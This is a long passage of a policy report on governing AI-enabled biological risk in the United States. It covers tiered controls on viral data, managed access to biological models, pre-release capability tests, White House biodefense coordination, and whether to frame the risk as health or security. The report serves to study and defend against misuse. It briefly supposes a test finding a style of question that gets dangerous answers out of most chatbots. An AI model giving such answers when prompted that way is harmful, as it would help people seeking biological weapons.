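| 1 | Genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of who used the data |
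| 2 | Measurements of which species an animal virus can infect | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how well human viruses spread, cause illness or evade immunity | Approval for each use, in a secure system |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure system |

In the secure systems, researchers run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and staff check what leaves the system. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way. At the upper levels, a researcher could train a model inside the system but could not take out its raw weights.

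The argument for this approach is that dangerous data are scarcer and more expensive than computing power. Fine-tuning an open model costs little, but measuring how thousands of mutations affect a virus takes a laboratory and skilled staff. There is also some evidence that data matter. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tests involving viruses. Adding viral data to Evo 2 later improved its predictions, as had happened with Evo 1. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that leaving data out also worked for protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training could undo it.

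This last finding weakens the case for releasing model weights on the grounds that the training data were filtered, but it supports controls on the data themselves. But public databases already hold huge numbers of viral genomes, and Bloomfield and colleagues would leave existing data alone. They assume that models need laboratory measurements as well as genomes to learn the most dangerous skills, though they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genomes alone. If that approach keeps improving, their levels will protect the wrong data.

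One proposal would have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would apply to private companies as well as grantees, and scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal them. These are sensible responses to complaints about earlier systems. Committees that control access to human genetic data at NIH can take months to decide, and scientists have little chance of challenging a refusal.

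Controls on biological data have a fair amount of support. More than 100 researchers endorsed them at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a federal office for biological data. Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that the government could pay for large new datasets to help cure diseases while limiting the riskiest ones to legitimate scientists. Guerra was more worried about open data from universities than about drug companies' data, which are mostly secret anyway. Data controls would slow science, because biologists share data freely and often find unplanned uses for it. They also do nothing about models that are already capable enough to be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*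 therefore treats data levels as one layer among several, alongside tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

### Managed access and tests of ability

Developers can also control access themselves. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sort biological tools into risk levels and would release only the lowest-risk ones to everyone in full. For the rest, they distinguish between a model's code, data and weights. Other scientists may need only the code to judge whether a method is new, while the weights give them the model's full capabilities. Users who work through the developer's servers would face lighter checks than those who want the weights. Google DeepMind does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version on its servers, but only academic and other non-commercial users can get the weights.

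This is the quickest option because it needs no new law, and it may widen access, since a small laboratory can use a hosted model without buying computers to run it. But developers can choose not to take part. An academic group may decline because it gains citations when others download and adapt its model, and because hosting costs money long after the grant ends. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting, which would help with the cost. Vetting users could also become an excuse to stop checking what they can do with the model. GovAI found that safety evaluations of general-purpose models focus less on the version for trusted users than on the public version, although the trusted version may be more capable.

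A third approach regulates models by what they can do, regardless of where their data came from. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that governments should evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if necessary. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues now want federal rules for models above set thresholds of computing power and biological ability, including mandatory tests before release and standards set by CAISI or a similar body. This approach is the most logical because it burdens only dangerous models, but it is also the hardest to carry out. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess biological risks, but gives them much discretion over how they do so. Most specialised biological models are too small and narrow to be covered.

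Critics question whether there is enough evidence for any of this. *AI biorisk a dose of reality*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, complained that prominent papers cited one another's assertions instead of concrete evidence, and that their proposals would do great harm to open-source AI and to science. The essay was mainly about chatbots, which researchers have since tested in real trials. The complaint still has some force for biological models. Experiments show that viral data improve a model's predictions about viruses, but nobody has shown that a model can design a more dangerous human virus. Guerra also thinks that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. These are good reasons to keep the rules narrow but weaker reasons to wait, because a model's release can't be undone if the evidence arrives later.

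### One university's model

Suppose a university has trained a model to predict which mutations let viruses escape antibodies. The team used public genomes of viruses that infect people, plus 50,000 new laboratory measurements made with harmless isolated proteins. It wants to publish everything so that vaccine developers can prepare for new variants.

The Select Agent Program has no authority over the model, and probably none over the experiments, since nobody handled a listed virus. If the university has federal funding, the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research might apply. That policy was mostly about laboratory work (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*), and even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen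 Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The university's lawyers might be unable to determine whether it applies. Without federal funding, the team could probably publish the model's weights immediately.

A close copy of the Select Agent Program would forbid public release of the model and limit its weights to registered laboratories. Under the data levels, the new measurements would probably fall into level 3, so the team would have to train the model in a secure system and leave the weights there. Under managed access, the team would judge the model's risk itself. A rule based on the model's abilities would require the team to run tests first.

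The tests are the best place to start, because they can show whether restrictions would achieve anything. The team could train a second version on the public genomes alone and test how many known escape mutations each version identifies, which involves no new virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public-data version finds 80% and the full version 82%. Anyone could then build something almost as good, so there is little point in restricting the full version. If the scores are instead 40% and 82%, the model's power comes from the new measurements. The team could then publish its paper, its code and the weaker version, keep the measurements and the full weights on a secure server, and let vaccine developers use the full version there. If 2,000 scientists applied and each check took an hour, vetting them would take one person about a year.

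No one is required to do any of this now, and a team competing for attention has reasons not to. NIH could change that fastest by making such a test a condition of its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept this as a stopgap, but they prefer a neutral regulator to an agency that funds the research it polices, and they want the rules to cover private laboratories too. CDC is a less obvious partner because it has no legal power over models and laboratories already wait years for it to issue a certificate. But its inspectors know how to vet people, approve transfers and investigate a loss, and whoever writes the rules should ask them what went wrong in the program's first 20 years.

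## Who coordinates federal biodefense?

No single official does. Several White House bodies share the job, and few of the people in them work on biology full time.

Federal biodefense needs a coordinator because so many departments do part of the work. DHS and HHS have the offices described so far. The Department of War has its own laboratories and develops drugs for troops, Energy runs the national laboratories, Agriculture protects livestock and crops, and the FBI investigates attacks. The heads of these departments answer to the president and can't give each other orders, even when one needs something from another. BARDA, for instance, can't use BioShield money against a new agent until DHS formally determines that the agent is a material threat. Departments can also make deals that exclude an office with a stake in them, as NIH and the Pentagon did when they left out BARDA.

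A good coordinator settles who does what before an emergency. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised waiting. Officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. If this had been the start of a pandemic, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

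### Strategies, czars and an empty office

The White House tends to focus on biological threats after a scare. President Obama appointed an "Ebola czar", Ron Klain, in October 2014, after an infected traveller had passed the virus to two nurses in Dallas. In 2016 the White House created a directorate for global health security and biothreats, according to CSIS. The first Trump administration broke up the directorate in 2018, and Biden restored it in 2021. According to the summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Center for Global Security Research (2026)), biosecurity policy had a clear direction in 2024, as officials responded to COVID-19, but by 2026 it was moving in an entirely different direction and the government had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating function.

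The national strategies have had a similar problem. The first National Biodefense Strategy, in 2018, put HHS in charge, according to AHA's *Administration unveils biodefense strategy*. But HHS had no authority over the other departments. In February 2020, as COVID-19 was arriving, GAO found that the departments had no clear process for making joint decisions. Biden's 2022 strategy moved leadership to the White House, and nobody has replaced it. According to *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), every administration since 1996 has published a strategy or plan for biological threats, but none has fully carried one out and Congress has never fully funded one.

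After COVID-19, Congress tried to make the coordinator's job permanent by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022. CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* reported that the aim was to formalise the work of earlier czars. The office opened in July 2023 and took over from the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams (AABB (2023)). Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor. The office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024, about half of the roughly 30 people working on biological security across the White House.

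The White House pandemic preparedness office was empty by the middle of 2025. Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who once commanded the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, to lead it. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* reported that experts were relieved by the choice, but Parker left within months. It is unclear whether he formally held the post, since Think Global Health wrote that summer that the office had had no director since the inauguration. The law that created the office was still in force but could not compel a president to staff it.

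The fullest account of the losses is a Washington Post report of 17 August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The White House also shut the NSC's health security unit, and reorganisations broke up the teams responsible for biological threats in DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In place of a large team, the White House relied on a changing handful of people, including a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA staffers with little experience in the field, and an Air Force doctor.

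These details come from anonymous former officials, who may think poorly of their successors. But the White House official who replied to the Post did not address its questions about staffing. The official said the administration was clearly committed to addressing AI and biological risks, and called Biden's screening policy inadequate despite all the staff who had worked on it.

The administration has two better defences. Robert O'Brien, Trump's first-term national security adviser, points to an order on the first day of the second term that told the NSC to strengthen biosecurity, and to Kadlec's nomination less than two weeks later (*How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*). Kadlec is a real expert, but he works at the Pentagon and can't coordinate other departments from there. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026) argues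 that presidents have always organised this work differently, and that a separate pandemic office had split pandemic planning from the rest of biodefense, so moving the work into the NSC made some sense. This is a fair defence of the structure, but it doesn't explain why so few people were left to do the work, and the Atlantic Council itself thinks the NSC needs more staff.

### Who leads now

The rebuilding began in July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo. Sara Brenner, a doctor and former senior FDA official, took over the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Brenner was the office's only employee at first, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Former officials praised both but thought two people would have to be very selective about what they took on.

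The table shows who held the main posts. Most of it comes from KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, which was current on 10 November 2026.

| Post | Holder | Position |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio | Also secretary of state |
| Director of the White House science office (OSTP) | Michael Kratsios | Responsible for all science and technology policy |
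| Head of the pandemic office | Sara Brenner | On loan from HHS |
| NSC director of bioresponse | Rachel Idowu | Reappointed by July 2026 |
| US coordinator for global health security | Vacant | |
| Head of ASPR | Sean Kaufman | Principal deputy; the White House's nominee for the top job |
| Director of BARDA | Gary Disbrow | |
| DHS chief medical officer | Sean Conley | |

The White House told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council handle pandemic preparedness together. With three councils sharing the job, an agency may not know which one can settle a dispute. Congress also asked for a lead coordinator for these threats within DHS, but the appointment does not seem to have been announced.

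It is also unclear which plan the government would follow in an outbreak. The pandemic office wrote an outbreak response playbook and gave it to the NSC when the office closed. One former official thought staff had since consulted it but did not know how closely they were following it. In July the campaign group American Oversight (2026) filed public-records requests to find out which plans were in use.

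### Who writes policy on AI and biology

OSTP comes closest to coordinating federal biodefense. It wrote the rules on DNA screening, and the AI Action Plan put it in charge of bringing government and industry together on screening, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. On 20 July 2026 it approved the new policy on high-risk life sciences research, which replaced Biden's 2024 rules on dangerous pathogen research (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The new policy calls for monitoring the dangers of AI as well as restricting laboratory work.

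HHS has a larger role than DHS in coordinating federal biodefense. Trump's May 2025 order told OSTP to write its guidance on dangerous research in coordination with the budget director and the national security adviser, and in consultation with the health secretary. It let OSTP's director choose which other departments to consult (Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025)), so HHS was guaranteed a say in the guidance and DHS was not. ASPR published the finished policy, and NIH's director defended it in The Wall Street Journal.

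The order set deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for different pieces of work. The July policy came out more than eight months after the last of these deadlines. A former official told NOTUS that the delays happened because the people working on these issues at the NSC and OSTP kept changing. Turnover plausibly explains much of the delay, since officials have to negotiate this kind of policy with many agencies and a newcomer has to restart many of those conversations. Policy disagreements may also have slowed the work.

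A second centre of power emerged on 29 September 2026, when the White House issued an executive order (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026) and announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Panjabi writes that the accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight of risks, including those to biosecurity. But it largely leaves the companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

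The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will put the accord into practice ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Six leading developers are part of the accord, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The Force has already told AI companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government (Wasinger and Yang (2026), *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*), so its report should come in about February 2027.

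The Force's public description doesn't mention biology, though the accord gives it a reason to take an interest. DHS has little visible part in the Force, and even CISA is absent, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Clayton runs the intelligence office whose biological threat team was one of those broken up. If a company reports that someone used its model to work on a dangerous virus, the Force will need to borrow people who can judge how serious that is. NBACC and CDC have such people, but there is no public sign that anyone has arranged to call them.

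A third effort may overlap with both. The Post cited a Politico report from August that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. This would give HHS another way to take part in the discussion.

### Three sets of proposals

In February 2026, a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), with Friedrichs as lead author, published the most detailed plan for fixing the coordination problem. The plan would create a White House Office of Biopreparedness inside the NSC. The office would review the country's medical countermeasures every year, give Congress a single investment plan for biodefense, and have "budget integration authority" like that of the director of national intelligence, who combines the intelligence agencies' requests into one budget.

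This power is the most valuable part of the proposal. The group counted about $30.3 billion in federal biodefense funding, roughly eight times ASPR's budget. The president's fiscal 2026 request would have cut $3.4 billion, or 11%, of that funding. A coordinator who sees all the budget requests before they reach Congress could ask why two departments are paying for similar drugs while nobody is paying for better masks. Agencies can ignore that question when it comes from the current White House staff.

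The proposal has two weaknesses. The intelligence director's budget power comes from a law, and an NSC office would probably need one too for its power to outlast the president who grants it. Separate subcommittees in Congress would also still write the budgets for DHS, HHS and the Pentagon, and could undo the single budget plan. Friedrichs knows from experience how little an office can do without such powers, but he may also favor a stronger office because he used to lead one in the White House.

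The Harvard plan by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and colleagues covers more ground. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser, and the contributors include Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, and Beth Cameron, who led the biothreats directorate. Many of the proposals are about work that no office now has the power to do, such as controlling sensitive biological data and requiring tests of capable AI models. If Congress adopted them, the White House would have more bodies to coordinate.

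The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has worked on leadership for longer than either group. In 2015 it wanted the vice president in charge, because a vice president can settle disputes between departments. The commission is now based at the Atlantic Council. A September article from the council recommends the commission's 2024 blueprint, as well as putting the national security adviser in charge, adding NSC staff and updating the national strategy. Putting the adviser in charge would be the quickest change, since the president could do it without Congress. But Rubio, the current adviser, already has two jobs, so a deputy would have to do most of the work. Panjabi, who serves on the commission, says it has also recommended tools to watermark and trace the output of biological design models. Investigators could use the tools if a suspicious sequence turned up in a DNA order.

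The plans would affect DHS and HHS differently:

| Plan | Effect on DHS | Effect on HHS |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS working group | Loses BioWatch, which would close | Keeps ASPR, BARDA and the stockpile; CDC runs a new national surveillance system and combines other agencies' data |
| Harvard (Belfer Center) | Shares in monitoring that runs all the time | The same, with most of the public health work |
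| Atlantic Council | Little direct change, though a stronger FBI effort to trace attacks could bring NBACC more work | Little direct change |

The CSIS plan would hurt DHS most. If CDC combined the data, the department's biosurveillance center would have little left to do. The plan would also move detection to HHS just as officials in the DHS science directorate say they have to rethink how they detect biological agents because of new technology (Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). There is a good argument for the plan, since health officials have to act on most of the results. But CDC has lost staff and would need money and people before taking this on.

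None of these plans would help much without more staff. An office with budget powers and two employees could not read all the budgets, and a national security adviser with no biologists on staff would have to rely on each department's own account of what it needed.

### Should a partner start at the White House?

The argument for starting there is that the most important decisions are made at that level. The CWMD Office wrote its AI report because a president ordered it, and most of its advice had no effect after the next president revoked the order. No DHS or ASPR official acting alone could have produced the November rules on DNA screening. A former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need somebody to "break the tie".

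White House teams disappear faster than agencies do. The White House pandemic office emptied less than two years after its first director started. The CWMD Office, this field's best example of an unstable agency, lasted more than eight years, and ASPR has existed since 2006. A partner who got to know the White House biosecurity staff in 2024 would have had almost no contacts left there a year later.

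The reply is right about work that takes years, such as a joint study with NBACC or a BARDA contract, but it is weaker for decisions with a deadline. Someone who wants the Super Intelligence Force to cover biology should approach it before its report is due, even if the Force does not exist in 2028.

OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at a biodefence meeting in July 2025, and in 2026 it briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A small nonprofit is unlikely to get that many meetings and would often do better to start with the agencies, because White House teams borrow many of their staff from there. Brenner, for example, came from HHS and Idowu from CDC. Staff on loan usually go back when a White House team breaks up, so a good agency contact may spend a year or two at the White House and still be useful afterwards.

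## Should AI-enabled biological risk be framed as a health problem or a security problem?

The frame partly determines which agencies handle AI-enabled biological risk. White House officials who see it as a security problem will tend to assign it to the National Security Council, DHS or the Pentagon, while those who see it as a health problem will look to HHS. Anyone who argues for one frame is therefore also arguing for particular agencies, which bring their own habits and critics in Congress.

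### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a security matter *securitization*. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with authority, such as a president, declares that something threatens the survival of a group, usually a country. The speaker wants an audience, such as a legislature or the voters, to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers or limits on people's rights. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", a line quoted in *'Securitization' revisited*.

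In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares calling something a security problem to making a bet or a promise, because saying the words is itself an act. An official who says them claims a special right to do whatever is necessary to stop the problem. Wæver doubts that more security is always better, because the label gives the state the leading role, which is not always an improvement, and leaders can use it to take control of an issue for their own ends.

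The theory explains how people come to treat something as a matter of survival, whether or not they are right, so it doesn't imply that the threat is imaginary. Later scholars added that an audience can give a formal mandate without moral support. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's approval for invading Iraq but not the British public's.

By this standard, American officials have only partly securitized AI-enabled biological risk. The Biden and Trump administrations both described it as a national security matter, but the measures that followed were mostly voluntary or routine. Even the November rules on DNA screening set conditions on research grants rather than using emergency powers.

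| Question | Security frame | Health frame |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | People who want to cause harm | Outbreaks, whatever caused them |
| What should officials do with information? | Keep it from attackers | Share it with anyone who can use it |
| What do they try first? | Restrictions and deterrence | Early detection and care |
| Who leads? | DHS, the FBI, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | HHS, state health departments and hospitals |
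| What do they tend to neglect? | Accidents and natural outbreaks | Attackers who adapt to the defences |

### HIV at the Security Council

In January 2000 the United States used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a debate on AIDS, chaired by Vice President Al Gore. The council had never discussed a health issue before, and China and Russia refused to take part because they thought it was the wrong forum, according to Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony*. Gore promised to ask Congress for another $150 million, which would bring US spending on international AIDS work to $325 million, California Healthline's *GORE* reported.

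The council passed Resolution 1308 that July, but it did much less than the speeches had implied. The resolution was mostly about peacekeepers (United Nations press release, 2000). In it, the council asked for more training and encouraged countries to offer their troops voluntary, confidential testing.

Larger sums came later. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in 2002, and in 2003 President George W. Bush pledged $15 billion for PEPFAR, the US programme against AIDS abroad. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006), in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, credit the security argument with winning political commitment and money. Smith and Whiteside (2010), in *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*, agree that the argument drew attention but found little evidence for it. Nobody can say how much of the money came from the security argument, because activists were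 also campaigning for treatment as a human right and the price of the drugs was falling, from about $10,000 per patient a year in 2000 to under $100 in 2010.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers of treating the disease as a security issue. Security language could bring awareness and resources, but it could also shift the work from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might help only where their own interests were at stake, and treat their soldiers and elites first. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat would undermine efforts to reduce stigma. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma, but that people who knew the dangers could reduce some of them.

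Some of the dangers of framing HIV as a security problem were real. Feldbaum and colleagues warn that countries which classified data on HIV in their armed forces made it harder to run prevention programmes for soldiers and the civilians around them. By 2007 there was also a backlash over funding. Smith and Whiteside quote the critic Roger England, who complained that HIV caused 3.7% of deaths but received 25% of international health aid.

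Even so, treating AIDS as a security problem seems to have been worthwhile. The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives. Security arguments helped raise the money, but it was mostly doctors and nurses who spent it, which may be why the worst of Elbe's fears did not come true.

### Indonesia's virus samples

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), which needed them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. Indonesia objected that companies in rich countries patented products made from viruses that developing countries gave away, then sold the products at prices developing countries could not afford.

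The refusal lasted for most of 2007. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* points out that this did not resolve the dispute. Western governments feared detecting a pandemic too late and did not want to give in to "viral blackmail", according to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, alleged without good evidence that the United States might turn the samples into weapons. Scientists had stored H5N1 sequences in a database at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which made the claim easier to believe.

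WHO's members reached a settlement in 2011 under which companies that use the shared flu viruses help pay for the network and commit to provide vaccines or other benefits in a pandemic. But other countries have also restricted access to their viruses. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get Zika samples, until the virus reached Puerto Rico and US scientists could collect their own, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.

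A health frame does not guarantee openness, because people share when they expect something in return. Although people usually associate secrecy with the security frame, Indonesia withheld its samples largely over money and fairness. In China, local officials hid early HIV outbreaks partly because they feared losing foreign investment, according to *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*.

An AI company will probably be readier to show officials a worrying test result if those officials can tell it something useful about real weapons programmes. The proposals to restrict data on dangerous viruses could also run into Indonesia's objection. If an American board decided who could use new measurements of a virus, the country that supplied the virus would reasonably want a say.

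### After the anthrax letters

The response to the 2001 anthrax letters is the clearest example of how framing a threat as a security problem can increase funding. NIH's biodefense spending rose from about $50 million in fiscal 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by mid-decade. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years.

Many microbiologists thought biodefense money was distorting their field, and in 2005 more than 700 of them signed an open letter to NIH's director. By their count, NIH had awarded 33 grants from 1996 to 2000 for work on a few bacteria that the government feared could be used as weapons, and 497 over roughly the next four years. Grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27%. NIH's leaders replied that the biodefense money was new and would not otherwise have gone to microbiology.

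The argument is still going. The New York Times wrote in November 2026 that after the letters the federal response "shifted" from natural disease to man-made threats, and Mauroni objected that it had instead expanded. Both descriptions seem partly right, because the total grew but most of the growth went to rare agents. Some of it also helped against natural disease. For example, the vaccine that doctors used against mpox in 2022 was one the government had bought in case of a smallpox attack.

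Security arguments worked less well on the public. In December 2002 the Bush administration announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists or a hostile state had the virus. Fewer than 40,000 took the vaccine. The vaccine had some serious side effects, nobody in the world had smallpox, and officials would not say how likely an attack was. Congress may accept a threat based on a classified briefing, but health workers deciding whether to be vaccinated do not get one. An Institute of Medicine committee later found that the government had never adequately explained its reasons for the plan.

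The attention also faded. CDC's emergency preparedness grants to states began at about $940 million in 2002 and were well below that twenty years later, even before adjusting for inflation.

### What secrecy would do to safety research

Some secrecy about AI and biology is necessary, because a list of the steps where weapons programmes failed would help anyone trying to avoid the same mistakes. But AI safety researchers need to compare results across many models, and classification would make that harder.

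Suppose a federal test shows that one style of question gets dangerous answers out of most chatbots. If officials classify the result, only companies with cleared staff can fix the fault. University groups, foreign developers and most publishers of open models would leave it in place because they wouldn't know about it. Many AI researchers are also foreign citizens, who generally can't get a US clearance.

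An arrangement between classifying research and publishing it openly would be better, but the government has found it hard to create one. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on versions of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets. Officials had no practical way to give those details only to the scientists who needed them, and in March 2012 the board backed full publication of revised papers. The secure data systems that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would partly solve this problem, since vetted researchers could use them without a security clearance.

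### Would scientists trust DHS?

DHS is best known for immigration enforcement, which is a serious handicap in working with scientists. More than half of the postdoctoral researchers in American science hold temporary visas. In February 2025, customs officers at Boston's airport cancelled the visa of Kseniia Petrova, a Russian researcher at Harvard Medical School, over undeclared samples of frog embryos. Petrova spent almost four months in custody and faced a smuggling charge. That May, DHS tried to stop Harvard from enrolling any foreign students, but a judge blocked it. A biologist on a visa who discovered something dangerous with an AI model would have good reason not to report it to the same department.

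In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory. Prosecutors brought 69 charges against him. The jury acquitted him of most of the plague charges but convicted him of others, mainly financial, and he went to prison. Other scientists could easily conclude that they should not report a loss. The CWMD Office proposed a safe harbor in 2024 to prevent this.

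Law enforcement agencies can earn scientists' trust if they put in the time. From about 2009, FBI agents attended student synthetic biology competitions and visited amateur laboratories so that people who saw something odd would know whom to call. DHS could try the same through NBACC or the Science and Technology Directorate, where scientists would be talking to other scientists. The department would also need to promise in writing not to share what scientists tell it with immigration officers. Until it does, CDC or a university is a better place for a biologist to take a concern, although CDC's parent department, HHS, has problems too.

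### What a health frame can miss

Health investigators tend to look first for natural causes, which are usually the right ones. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. State officials blamed poor hygiene among the restaurants' staff. The contamination was revealed as deliberate about a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers.

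Officials who rank diseases by the harm they do now will undervalue rare catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-enabled pandemic that kills 10 million Americans. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, about the same as a mild flu season. But in nearly every year there would be no deaths, so the threat would not show up in the statistics that health agencies use to set priorities.

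Attackers can also choose an agent because it resists the drugs in the stockpile, whereas a natural outbreak would involve such an agent only by chance. A planner who thinks only about natural outbreaks might therefore spend too much on a single drug.

The health frame is strongest on accidents. A well-meaning researcher who follows bad advice from a chatbot has no hostile intent for the FBI to discover, and the threat of retaliation would not prevent the mistake. Good laboratory practice and early detection would still help.

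### The words that NIH dropped

The health frame has been losing political support as well. In early 2026 NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, told its staff to remove both the security term "biodefense" and the health term "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages, according to a Nature investigation that Scientific American republished. NIAID (2026) now aims to deal with the infections that most affect Americans today and to study immunology, allergies and autoimmune disease.

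The leaders of NIH and the institute gave their reasons in a journal commentary, *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026). They write that many Americans lost trust in the institute during COVID-19, when it became a symbol of lockdowns and mandates, and that its work did not prevent the pandemic or spare the country one of the highest rates of excess deaths in the developed world. They think the best preparation is to treat common infections better, since nobody can accurately predict the next outbreak. At an event that month, Powers suggested the phrase "people preparedness" for the idea that people who eat well and exercise are less likely to fall seriously ill.

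Critics told Nature that this was a false choice. Nahid Bhadelia of Boston University said that chronic illness makes a pandemic worse, so the country needs to work on both. She added that the institute's earlier research had helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines in record time. Gronvall called the new approach "full of hubris", because scientists do know which groups of viruses are likeliest to cause pandemics. Zheng (2026) adds in *Beyond Pandemic Preparedness* that viral infections can set off autoimmune disease long afterwards, so it is odd to neglect one to study the other. In a letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), three Maryland lawmakers asked for an analysis of how the change would affect the development of vaccines and other countermeasures.

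The leaders are right that trust matters, and better treatment of ordinary infections would also help in an emergency. But their argument from the death toll is weak. As they say themselves, the institute does not set policy, so the number of American deaths is a poor measure of its research's value. The difficulty of predicting outbreaks is also a better reason to study many virus families than to study fewer.

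A lot of money depends on whether the risk is framed as a health problem or a security problem. About a third of the institute's budget, roughly $2.2 billion, pays for work on emerging diseases and biodefense, twice what Congress gave BARDA for advanced research and development in 2026. Under the agreement that came to light in September, some of this work may move from a health agency to the Pentagon.

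### Which frame persuades people?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on which frame makes people take AI-enabled biological risk seriously. The closest well-known evidence is about climate change. In 2012 Teresa Myers, Matthew Nisbet and colleagues had 1,127 Americans read articles that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, health or national security. The health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security version seemed to anger some of those who already doubted that climate change was a problem.

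The study offers only weak support for a health frame, because people who feel hopeful may not support a law, and because the study predates COVID-19, which made public health a partisan subject. A similar experiment on AI and biology would be cheap, and advocates would do well to fund one before spending more on campaigns.

The record in Congress doesn't settle the question either. Supporters of H.R. 3029, the screening bill that has advanced furthest, favour its light touch for reasons of business and innovation. Security language may help to recruit conservatives such as Senator Cotton, a sponsor of S. 3741. But the renewal of ASPR's programmes failed over drug shortages, and framing the risk differently would probably not have saved it.

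### Frames that combine the two

Combining the health and security frames is an old idea. The US national security strategy of 1999 was the first to state that health problems could compromise national security, according to *Dimensions of Health Security*. The most developed recent version of the combined frame is *resilience*, a term Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use in the title of their report. An attacker has less to gain if the country can detect an outbreak early, treat the sick and keep working, so good hospitals help deter attacks, and they are useful even if no attack comes.

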